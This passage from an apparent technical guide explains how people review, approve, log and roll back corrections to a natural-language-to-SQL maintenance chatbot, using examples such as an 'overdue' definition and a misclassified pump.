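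Sometimes the review should keep both meanings of a phrase. *TAHOE* describes a store that keeps competing interpretations of the same phrase and marks each as general, specific to one database or specific to one user. The planner's "overdue" could then leave out jobs waiting for parts while the safety manager's includes them. The answer should state which meaning it uses, or the planner and the safety manager will compare figures that count different jobs. *TAHOE* tested lessons from benchmark errors and left users' feedback for later work.

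A reviewer should check a correction more thoroughly before promoting it to an approved query, because colleagues will then see a badge beside its answers. One person needs to check the SQL and another the rule, unless the same person can do both. They should also run the query on data for which likely wrong versions would return different results, such as data with a closed late job and a pump entered under an unusual type.

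### Approving, logging and undoing a change

Apache Airflow's *Natural language to SQL* describes how this widely used tool for running data jobs can pause a job after the model writes a query and wait for a reviewer to approve it. The organisation can also let the reviewer edit the SQL, and Airflow then checks the edited version against its safety rules again. By default, the rules allow only a single statement that reads data.

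Those rules protect the database, not the answer. A pump query without the "open" filter only reads data, so it would pass before and after an edit. An edited query should also go through the tests for required filters and known totals. The reviewer needs to see results too, which Airflow's step doesn't produce because it writes the query without running it. If W3 is waiting for parts, the screen for a new definition might show:

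| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Overdue | Open and past the due date | Open, past the due date and not waiting for parts |
| Late pumps at North | 2 | 1 |
| Overdue jobs at all sites | 5 | 4 |

A manager who can't read SQL could still notice that P2 has dropped off the list and decide whether it should.

Changes to records need a stricter screen that lists every affected row with its old and new values. For example, an instruction to set the type to "pump" wherever it contains that word would also change "pump motor" to "pump". The safest design is probably to open P2's record in the maintenance software and let someone with permission edit it there. If the chatbot writes to the database, it should first check that the old value hasn't changed, so that it doesn't overwrite a colleague's newer edit.

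The log should record who asked for each change, who approved it, the full text before and after, and the reason. Airflow's ordinary log isn't enough, because it includes the generated SQL only at the debug level and cuts it off at 500 characters.

Being able to undo a correction matters even with careful review, because *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) notes that wrong entries get into agents' memories despite human inspection and then affect later tasks. GenEdit can return its whole store to an earlier checkpoint, but that also discards any good corrections made since. Keeping each correction separate makes it possible to remove just one, along with any variants the system made from it.

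After a bad rule is removed, the system still has to notify the people who have already used its figures. To do this, it needs a record of who received each answer and the query behind it. Searching for answers that cited the corrected record will miss those that wrongly left it out. For example, an answer of 1 late pump cited only P1, so a search for P2 wouldn't find it. The system has to rerun the saved queries on the saved records, with P2's type corrected, and find the answers that change.

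The system should send a notice only when the earlier answer was wrong at the time it was given. P2 was a pump all along, so the morning's answer of 1 was wrong, and the system should notify whoever used it to plan the crew's day. It doesn't need to send a notice when an answer was right at the time and the count has changed only because the crew has since closed a job.
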